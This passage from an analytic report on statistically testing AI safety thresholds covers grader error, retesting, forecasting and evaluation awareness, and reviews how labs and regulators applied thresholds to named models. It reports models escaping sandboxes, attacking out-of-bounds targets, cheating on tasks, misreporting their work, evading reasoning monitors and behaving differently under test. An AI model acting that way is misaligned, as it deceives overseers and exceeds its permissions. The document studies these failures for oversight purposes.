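The trials also have to be independent. If a tester asks 30 questions 100 times each, 3,000 safe answers are good evidence about those 30 questions, but the sample of what users might ask is still only 30. Asking each question only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives some of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely next word, and gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of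 them. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

### A measured rate below the limit can still fail

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and a model gives 40 forbidden responses to 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 4 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would give 40 or fewer about 8 per cent of the time, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is above the limit, at about 5.2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below 5 per cent, the model could give at most 38 forbidden responses.

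Published limits rarely make this distinction. China's national standard lets a model answer up to 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse, or 5 per cent. If those 300 were a random sample of all such questions users might ask, the upper bound on the true rate for a model that answered 15 would be about 7.6 per cent. To show that the true rate is below 5 per cent, a model could answer at most eight.

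### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Three million answers would take human graders 50,000 hours at a minute each, so developers mostly use language models as graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from 1978 that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For violations, the formula is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

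The catch rate is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If a grader catches 70 per cent of violations and raises no false alarms, an observed violation rate of 4.5 per cent means a true rate of 4.5/0.7, or 6.4 per cent, so a model that appeared to meet a 5 per cent limit actually exceeds it. If the 4.5 per cent came from 1,000 prompts, the upper bound on the true rate is about 8.2 per cent.

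The catch rate is itself estimated from a sample of answers that people have labelled. If the grader caught 70 of 100 known violations, its real catch rate could plausibly be from 60 to 79 per cent, so the true violation rate could be from 5.7 to 7.5 per cent. That range does not include the uncertainty from sampling the prompts. Those 100 violations may also come from an older model whose bad answers were easier to spot.

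False alarms distort the measured rate even more when violations are rare. In the earlier example of the Safe RLHF cost model, they raised a true rate of 2.5 per cent to a measured rate of about 15.8 per cent. The formula recovers the 2.5 per cent only if the developer uses the correct false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. An estimate of 13 per cent would give a corrected rate of 3.8 per cent, and an estimate of 15 per cent would give 1.1 per cent.

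*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between the grader's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. A grader with a gap of 0.2 needs roughly 25 times as much data as a perfect grader to reach the same precision. According to the paper, researchers still routinely report uncorrected grader scores without confidence intervals.

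### Testing until the model passes

A 95 per cent bound allows a 5 per cent chance of error on one test. Suppose a model's true violation rate is exactly 5 per cent, so it should fail a test for "under 1 in 20". It still has a 4.9 per cent chance of answering 59 prompts without a violation. If the developer retests with new prompts after each failure, the chance of passing within ten attempts is 39 per cent. A reader who sees only the successful test would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

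Passing a retest on the same prompts is weaker evidence of safety, because a developer who adjusts the model after each failure is partly training it to pass those particular prompts. The usual remedy is a held-out test, like the one at the end of HC-RLHF, but if the model fails and the developer changes it in response, the next test needs fresh prompts.

A developer who expects several attempts can divide the permitted chance of error among them. With ten planned attempts, each gets 0.5 per cent instead of 5, and the number of clean answers needed per attempt rises from 59 to 104. If the number of attempts is unknown, the first can get 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The first test then needs 72 clean answers and the tenth needs 194. These increases are modest, given that ten attempts with 59 answers each would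 carry a 39 per cent chance of error.

These corrections still require the developer to fix the size of each test beforehand. Other methods allow a tester to check the result after every answer and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through gambling. A tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is at least 5 per cent. Each acceptable answer multiplies the money by 1.05, and each violation multiplies it by 0.05. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the game is fair:

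0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If the true rate is above 5 per cent, the odds are worse. A tester who reaches $20 can therefore stop and reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence. With no violations this takes 62 answers, only three more than the fixed test. A violation wipes out 95 per cent of the money, which takes another 62 clean answers to win back. A tester who expects some violations can bet less, say with multipliers of 1.025 and 0.525. Reaching $20 without a violation then takes 122 answers, but each violation sets the tester back only about 26 clean answers.

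In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply bets of this kind to a different question, how likely the next session is to contain a new kind of failure. Developers often fix failures as they find them, so they may care most about ones they haven't seen yet. The method puts an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session, and the developer can stop testing when the bound falls below a chosen limit.

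Li and colleagues tried the method on real sessions with coding agents and identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance of encountering a new kind started at about 15 per cent and fell slowly. Certifying that it was below 10 per cent took 3,045 sessions on average with perfect labels. When they let a cheap grader label most sessions and checked a random sample, they needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. The method also treats all failures alike, so a new way of misnaming a file counts as much as a new way of deleting a customer's database.

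Many developers test on hand-picked cases, which these statistics don't cover. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), common advice is to assemble 10 to 50 cases that cover unusual situations and likely failures. Even 50 clean results on random prompts would only put an upper bound of about 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. Hand-picked cases are good for finding faults, but they don't support a claim about the failure rate, because nobody knows how often users will produce similar ones.

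### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

No developer can check a claim such as "under 1 in a billion" by hand. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and that chance differs from prompt to prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to assess such claims by measuring this chance for each test prompt, looking at how fast it rises among the riskiest ones, and extending the trend.

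They transform each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggest that these points should lie close to a straight line. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is three quarters:

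| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁵, or about 1 in 340 |

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per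 cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for anyone deciding whether a model meets a limit, though it is impressive for a method that uses ten data points. A particular sentence is also easier to test for than harmful help in general, which can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for ones that contained the key information. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

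When harmful answers are rare, estimating how often a model gives them by sampling whole answers takes many tries. *Estimating Tail Risks* reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the real model is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test with 500 tries would probably have found no harmful answers. The researchers matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Making the unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The researchers also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude,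 so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how this can go wrong. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a service that receives ten billion will see about a hundred. The trend among the ordinary prompts then has little to do with the worst case. On real user prompts that the dataset marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. (The failure they measured was mild, a response that begins with an offensive word.)

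They propose training the model until its riskiest responses follow the predicted line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a simulated maze with traps. Forecasts for the toxic prompts improved less. The training can presumably help only with kinds of prompt already in the developer's training data, and unfamiliar kinds of attack are a large part of the worry.

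### Test prompts and real use

Developers usually write test prompts to be difficult, or choose ones that have caused trouble before. Such prompts help find faults, but a violation rate of 5 per cent on them might correspond to 1 in 100,000 in ordinary use. A model that improves on the test may also get worse elsewhere.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of violation, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

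Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a violation rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of violation that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, predictions from the simulation were right 92 per cent of the time, while those from the difficult prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

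However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as the tools available to the model, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main difference.

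Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data. But simulations using either source can easily miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

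When testers know how their prompts differ from real ones, they can reweight the results. If they test coding requests twice as often as users make them, each violation on a coding request counts as half a violation. Li and colleagues build this into their method, but reweighting requires the actual proportions of each kind of request, and nobody knows in advance what attackers will try.

### Models that recognise a test

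Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they do. A model might refuse more often in a test than it would with a real user. It might also perform below its full ability in a test of dangerous abilities.

Researchers measure whether models recognise tests in several ways, with very different results. The simplest is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests, and mistook 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for twelve models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

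A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. Another method is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases on two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on one such test.

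However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised one. A third method looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* reports such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude.

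How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear, and the studies summarised in *A Model Organism* disagree. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. The safest response for now is probably to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's simulated conversations were much harder to recognise than its traditional tests, with recognition rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

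### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even with realistic prompts, someone has to decide what counts as a violation or a success. Suppose a model gives clear instructions for something forbidden in 20 of 1,000 cases and partial instructions with a warning in another 40. Its violation rate is 2 per cent if partial instructions are acceptable and 6 per cent if they aren't, so the definition determines whether it meets a 5 per cent limit.

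METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a real example, although it concerned ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

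| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a policy required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold by the first rule and above it by the other two. The first rule is the least cautious here, since a model that gets around restrictions has shown some ability by doing so. Even by that rule, the upper end of the interval is 40 hours, so the result wouldn't show that the model's time horizon was below 24 hours.

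METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended mostly on judgement and only a little on the test METR had designed for the purpose. A developer or regulator that wants to decide the matter by a test score has to fix the scoring rule, including how to treat cheating, before anyone sees the results.

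### Safety margins

One way to allow for all these errors is to require a measured rate well below the limit. The EU's Code of Practice calls for such a margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin needed for sampling error depends on the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 5 per cent, a model passes if it has 38 violations or fewer, which is a margin of 1.2 percentage points.

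A developer also has to think about the true rate, because a model only just below the limit will usually fail:

| True violation rate | Chance of passing with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | About 320 |
| 3% | 94% | About 830 |
| 4% | 41% | About 3,700 |
| 4.5% | 16% | About 15,600 |
| 4.9% | 6% | About 400,000 |

Li, Hays and colleagues prove a similar result for new kinds of failure, where certifying a rate very close to the limit can take arbitrarily long. This gives developers a useful incentive to make a model somewhat safer than the limit requires, because doing so can save a great deal of testing.

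Larger samples don't correct for a poor grader or unrealistic prompts, so those errors need a separate margin. Suppose real use could produce five times as many violations as the test, the upper end of the usual error in OpenAI's simulations. To keep the rate in real use below 5 per cent, the true rate on the test prompts then has to be below 1 per cent. If the grader catches only 70 per cent of violations, the detected rate has to be below 0.7 per cent. After allowing for sampling error, the model can have at most two detected violations in 1,000 prompts, instead of 38. With an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the developer would need about 1,800 prompts with no detected violations.

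Setting a margin of this kind requires some idea of how large the error could be. If a model behaves better because it recognises the test, the test results can't show the size of the error, because they look the same whether the difference in behaviour is small or large. The developer would have to compare them with the model's behaviour in real use, as Williams and colleagues did after each release. By then, a mistaken pass may already have caused harm.

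## Case reports and audits: thresholds applied to real models

Developers have described only a few cases of applying a safety threshold to a named model. For Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, their developers had to make a decision even though they could not tell from their tests whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could substantially help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out this capability, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security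 for the model's weights.

A rule of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of planning tasks. A model that completes 7 of 20 has a measured rate of 35 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 56 per cent, so the developer can't rule out that it has reached the threshold. If the model completed 70 of 200, the bound would be about 41 per cent and the developer wouldn't need the safeguards. Developers therefore have a reason to test thoroughly. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose reverses the burden, because it applies only once the lower end of the interval is above zero.

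The drawback is that outsiders learn little about the model from the decision. Later figures were also inconclusive. In the protocol-writing trial described earlier, Opus 4 stayed below the ratio Anthropic had set as a warning sign.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was in the same position in August 2026, when it concluded that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyber attacks. This had greater consequences than Anthropic's decision, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused work on Astra, about two weeks of other reinforcement learning, and its largest frontier training run. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Classifiers check the model's internal activity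 at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed.

OpenAI had a recent reason to do this. In July, one of its unreleased models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. A capability threshold has the same weakness, since it can't trigger safeguards for an ability the developer hasn't noticed.

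OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI initially gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, obedience to restrictions, honesty towards users and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It includes outside evaluations by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In September, after publishing the card, OpenAI (2026) changed some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra therefore has to check which version of a test OpenAI used.

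AISI also ran simulated cyber exercises before the release, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3 per cent. In some runs Astra continued after an explicit instruction that any target not on the list was out of bounds. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have recognised the simulation, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate for the public version. A violation-rate threshold could limit this kind of figure, but OpenAI's framework sets no maximum for it.

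The Critical threshold thus changed how OpenAI trained, monitored and distributed Astra, but public release depended on a judgement that the safeguards were good enough, rather than on the threshold itself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing number

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, this time because of the model's behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

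Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI did not disclose a numerical threshold or the model's scores.

The decision looks like the enforcement of a limit. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. In the terms used earlier, performance loss had fallen and safety loss had risen. A large enough gain in persistence could have offset the extra deception under a fixed penalty, but not under a limit. However, Rai (2026) also quotes Jain in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything involving safety and alignment, so OpenAI might have accepted the same behaviour from a much more useful model.

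Jain's comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests a relative threshold, under which a new model must be no worse than the last one. Checking this takes a lot of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model misreports its work in 20 of 500 tasks and the new one in 30 of 500. The observed rate has risen from 4 to 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, so the new model may be no worse. With 5,000 tasks per model and the same rates, the interval runs from a rise of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.9.

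A threshold set relative to an earlier model can also loosen over time. If a company counts a one-point rise as "similar" at each release, ten releases can add ten points. The choice of baseline also matters, because the baseline here, GPT-6 Astra, was the model that attacked out-of-bounds targets in AISI's simulations.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a failure of honest reporting, which was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The two decisions are consistent if the new failure is much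 milder than the old one. It may be, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without a stated threshold and scores for GPT-6.1.

### xAI's scores

xAI published both a limit and a result. Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model mentioned earlier, exceeded the limit on the MASK benchmark, and xAI released it anyway. The company's later figures for Grok 4.20's refusals were much better, but came from its own choice of questions.

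xAI's MASK limit was very lenient, but the company had published the number, so ailabwatch could see that it had made an exception. OpenAI's bar for GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release, but outsiders couldn't tell what the bar was or whether OpenAI had applied it consistently. In these cases, no company had a standard that was both strict and checkable.

Refusal rates on single questions may also reveal little about how a model behaves in real use, because it may refuse at first and then give in as a conversation develops. Anthropic argued this in a November 2026 paper, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

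### A small and selective record

All four cases come mainly from the companies' own accounts, and four is too few to show how often thresholds work. The bigger problem is that the cases are a skewed sample, because models that pass their tests easily don't get written about, and models that a company drops early may never have a public name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra "normal course", according to thezvi. If so, OpenAI may have withheld other models without announcing it.

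It is hard to judge how strict a company's safety threshold is without knowing how many models it reviewed. Withholding one of two candidates would suggest a demanding threshold, while withholding one of fifty would suggest a lenient one, unless the other 49 were much safer. Companies could easily fix this by publishing how many candidates they reviewed and how many failed, even if they didn't name the models.

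### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

A dangerous model may do harm inside a company or escape from it before the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI now reviews models before that point, as it explained in its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk. The table combines that post with the summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What OpenAI relies on |
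|---|---|---|
| Research | The model escapes from its test environment | Sandboxes with few permissions, virtual machines and network barriers; no live internet in frontier training |
| Internal use | The model can reach the internet, Slack and company code, and may get round restrictions or leak data | Alignment tests, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | Misuse or misbehaviour on a large scale | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful activity |

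Evidence from one stage doesn't carry over easily to the next. A model that behaved well in a sandbox had little chance to misbehave, so the review before internal use has to rely more on alignment tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

These controls had an unplanned test on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alert met the 30-minute target that OpenAI had set in August, and most of the delay came after it.

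OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, IT之家 reports. This limit is measurable and useful, but it covers only the time after the command. If people take two hours to understand an alert and agree to stop, the new system shortens only the last part of the delay.

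OpenAI's own people still make the decision, and its 2025 framework lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Neither the framework nor the GPT-6.1 decision gives a score at which leadership would have to say no.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI proposed a more demanding form of evidence in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

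Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as release. OpenAI's proposal concentrates on training, which makes sense after July and September, when models got out before anyone was considering their release.

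OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They are early and set no pass mark, and OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

Four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI give an idea of what such an argument could look like. They are listed by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

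- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions;
- strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flagged no attempts in a million independent internal sessions. By the rule of three, the rate of attempts that the monitors can detect is below about 3 in a million. If the monitors catch only half of all attempts, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 6 in a million. If a model can reliably hide its reasoning, a clean record gives no bound. One of OpenAI's own findings weakens the fourth claim. In the passages from the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

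Someone still has to decide how far to rely on each claim in a safety case, but the developer has to write that judgement down, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models through the same kind of interface customers use. AISI's exercises went further because OpenAI's safeguards were off. But a model's behaviour in a test is weak evidence of whether the company's monitors work or whether staff ignore their alerts.

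In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously and cover how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security, and alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

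OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below come from thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; narrower than METR had proposed |
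| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR can sample intermediate versions of the model and read monitoring records from the training run, which no customer can do. This access gives it a chance to find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

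The assessors also see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

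None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. This is a serious omission for thresholds, because an assessor could confirm that a monitor catches 80 per cent of planted attacks and still not know whether OpenAI had overruled its advisory group.

### How independent they are

OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope of each assessment with them. The terms for Apollo give some protection against interference. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI gives a formal statement or Apollo confirms the information itself. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

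These terms should make outright suppression difficult. They are less effective against a narrow scope, because an assessor can't report that evidence is missing if it never knew the evidence existed. Mikita Balesni, who left OpenAI shortly before, recalls that outside auditors bargained for small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He and two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dispute with the company is a reason for some caution, but the published terms support their main point.

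Money and future business can also affect an evaluator's independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator whose main audience is the company's own researchers is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

A government body such as AISI depends on developers for access, though not for income. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) says British regulation lacks statutory powers to obtain models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

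### Who can stop a release

Neither AISI nor the four assessors can block a model's release. AISI found its 29.2 per cent rate in a version of Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, and the release went ahead. An evaluator without the power to block can publish its findings, warn or withdraw its cooperation. Publication may be enough if customers and regulators respond, but it works slowly.

American state laws have so far put more weight on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53, under which companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The report warns that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the power to verify may have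 little effect.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit. OpenAI made three release decisions between 3 September and 17 November 2026: it released GPT-6 Astra, withheld GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2. An annual auditor would arrive too late for most such decisions, but could do what outsiders can't do now, which is compare them, ask for the scores behind each and see whether the company had used the same threshold.

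Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, which would help customers find out who had checked a model but wouldn't make a vague threshold easier to audit.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body discussed here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers apply mainly to models already in use. The European Code also lets each developer choose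 its own level of acceptable risk, so the Commission may have to argue that the chosen level was wrong before it can act on a model that met it.

Courts could also enforce safety limits. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike an evaluator's report, a court order can bind a company, but judges will also have few agreed limits to apply.

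### Proving that a result came from the model

Readers who accept a test still have to trust that the published score came from the model on sale. Cryptography can remove some of the need for that trust. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights, which would change if any weight changed. The developer then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with those weights gave the stated answers to the stated prompts. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

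Proving cryptographically that a particular model produced an output takes a lot of computing. A 2024 system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A single pass can cover a whole short answer, so proving 1,000 answers would take about ten days. Leading models are much larger, and an agent in a cyber exercise may write millions of tokens. Secure hardware needs less computing. The chip signs a record of which program and weights it ran, but the reader has to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer.

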